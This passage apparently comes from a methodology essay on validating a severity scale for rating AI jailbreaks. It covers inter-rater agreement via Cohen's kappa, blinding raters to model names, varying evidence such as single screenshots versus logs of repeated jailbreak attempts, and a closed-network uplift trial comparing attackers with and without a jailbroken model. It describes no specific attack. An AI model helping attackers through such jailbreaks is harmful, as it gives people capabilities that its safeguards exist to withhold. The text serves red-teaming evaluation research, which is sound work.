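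Simple percentages of agreement would make the scale look more reliable than it is. Suppose two raters each call 80% of cases CJS-0. If they chose those cases at random, they would still agree on whether a case was CJS-0 in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. If they actually agree on 84%, the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. For the full scale, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between CJS-0 and CJS-4 as worse than one between CJS-3 and CJS-4. The organisers should also calculate agreement for each axis to find out which definitions need rewriting.

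Raters should score some of the same files again months later, as Wunder and colleagues' participants did. They should also state how sure they are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated, before and after a discussion, how much AI would add to the risk in one attack scenario. Some were much more confident than others. If raters in a trial discuss their scores, the trial would need to record the scores from before the discussion too, since raters may agree afterwards only because the most confident person persuaded them.

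The organisers could randomly vary the files they give raters to test for specific problems. Half the raters could get a named baseline while the others chose their own, which would show how much disagreement comes from the baseline. Some could see a single screenshot and others a log of 50 attempts at the same jailbreak. If the screenshot got lower severity scores, the raters would be confusing severity with strength of evidence. The organisers could also hide the model's name from some raters to see whether companies' employees are more lenient when they recognise their own product.

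Raters could agree on a wrong score. For example, if they all used the same outdated list of public tools, they could all wrongly give a jailbreak zero for capability gain. The trial would therefore need a second stage in a closed test network, where people of known skill attempted attacks with either the baseline tools alone or those tools plus the jailbroken model. If the model helped no more with jailbreaks that scored 4 for capability gain than with those that scored 1, the levels would need new definitions.
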